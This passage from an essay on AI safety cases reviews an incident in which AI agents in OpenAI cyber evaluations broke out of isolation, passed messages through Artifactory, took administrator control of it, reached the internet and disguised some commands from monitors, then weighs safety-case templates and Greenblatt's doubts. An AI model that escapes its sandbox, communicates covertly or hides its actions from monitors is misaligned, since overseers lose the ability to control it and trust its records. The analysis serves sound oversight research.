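**The confidence in the isolation.** OpenAI had evidence against its isolation well before the attack:

- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
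- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable, and responders then found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline and blocked the routes it knew about.
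- On 7 July, the company resumed its cyber evaluations. Agents had a new message board the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the messages as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says their significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, but concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

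The claim that the agents were isolated had therefore been refuted by late June. The repairs in early July gave reason to believe only that the known routes were closed. To resume the tests, OpenAI needed evidence that the agents, which had already found several routes, would not find another. Similarly, researchers who patched KataGo against one attack learned, when they trained a new attacker, that the patch did not rule out other attacks.

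OpenAI now says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also ran the test with the instructions and software from its public products, and found attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Both results are encouraging, but they come from an incident OpenAI had already studied, so they are weaker evidence about future incidents.

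Later events justify that caution. In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with more safeguards. Three weeks later, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI has since said that the July incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

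The incident also affects how far anyone can trust an agent's records. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may be about different records, in which case a safety case has to specify which record it relies on. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storage that nobody can edit afterwards, which prevents later changes to a record but doesn't ensure that the record was accurate when it was stored.

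METR's findings have limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

### Claims without arguments, and cases that start too late

Feakins and colleagues object to how the cyber template deals with novel attacks. The template puts evidence directly beneath the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. The evidence is that the developer monitors for new attacks, has a procedure for revising the safety case and can take the model offline in an emergency.

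The fault is in the argument as well as the diagram. A developer monitors for new attacks because they might happen, so monitoring can't show that there is no risk of them. The evidence could better support a weaker claim, like the one Barrett and colleagues filled in, that the developer would detect a new attack and withdraw the model in time. Goemans and colleagues list doubts about whether monitoring is fast enough and whether developers would shut a model down, and leave them to be resolved in a full safety case. They also acknowledge that a developer can't effectively take back a model that people have downloaded.

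They could fairly reply that a template is supposed to have gaps. They could also reply that the notation lets an author leave out an obvious argument, but that doesn't apply here because this step is the least obvious one in the template.

The broader complaint is that these cases begin when development is nearly over. Feakins and colleagues compare AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because nothing went wrong in the final tests. For an AI model, those decisions include which data to leave out of training and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. They also criticise proposals to write a separate safety case for each stage, since a decision at one stage affects the others.

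The Hugging Face incident supports them on both points. It happened during a test of a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a case about release would not have covered it. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are similarly limited to models that the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. The stages were also connected, because the agents that built the July message board had been in training while an earlier board and a route to the internet were open. A safety case for the evaluation alone might have omitted this.

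Goemans and colleagues deliberately limited their template to release decisions, and expected later safety cases to help developers decide whether to start or continue training. OpenAI's guidelines partly do this, but they start at reinforcement learning, when the developer has already chosen the model's design and most of its data.

Feakins and colleagues offer their own example, whose top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The example covers two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction, each with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Using evidence from the whole life of the system is an improvement. However, the example is only an illustration, and a real case would need an argument that no other hazard could lead to a catastrophe, which starting the safety case earlier does not provide.

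### Greenblatt's doubts

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that even well-written safety cases will do much good. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), he argues that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies probably won't be able to show that the risk of catastrophe is very low, and that this failure probably won't make them stop. Feakins and colleagues report that he also thinks the approach has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. One such effect could be confirmation bias, which Leveson worries about in safety cases.

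Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. On this view, Greenblatt's complaint applies to cases written at the end to confirm a decision. The cyber template, which several AISI researchers helped write, argues more modestly that even an imperfect case makes the reasoning more rigorous and shows where people disagree. OpenAI could add that its dissent reports reward someone for finding faults, although the dissenter and the leaders who hold vetoes may all work for the company that wants to train the model.

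None of this resolves Greenblatt's doubt about whether companies would stop. OpenAI's best evidence that it would is its recent conduct. In August it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence about how its models behaved, and in September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception than in the previous model. OpenAI can evidently accept some delay, but it acted after security incidents and bad test results, which does not show that it would stop merely because a safety case was unconvincing. Anthropic's new policy supports Greenblatt's doubt, since it broke promises that, in thezvi's view, many people had relied on when making important decisions.

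Greenblatt was one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident for METR. Their work is good evidence for his view that direct investigation can teach people a great deal without a safety case. The events of June are evidence in favor of safety cases. OpenAI's responders had already discovered that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, and the run continued. A safety case could have stated that the agents can't communicate, and named someone who had to stop the run if that turned out to be false. That person could still have let it continue, but would have had to explain why the messages did not matter.
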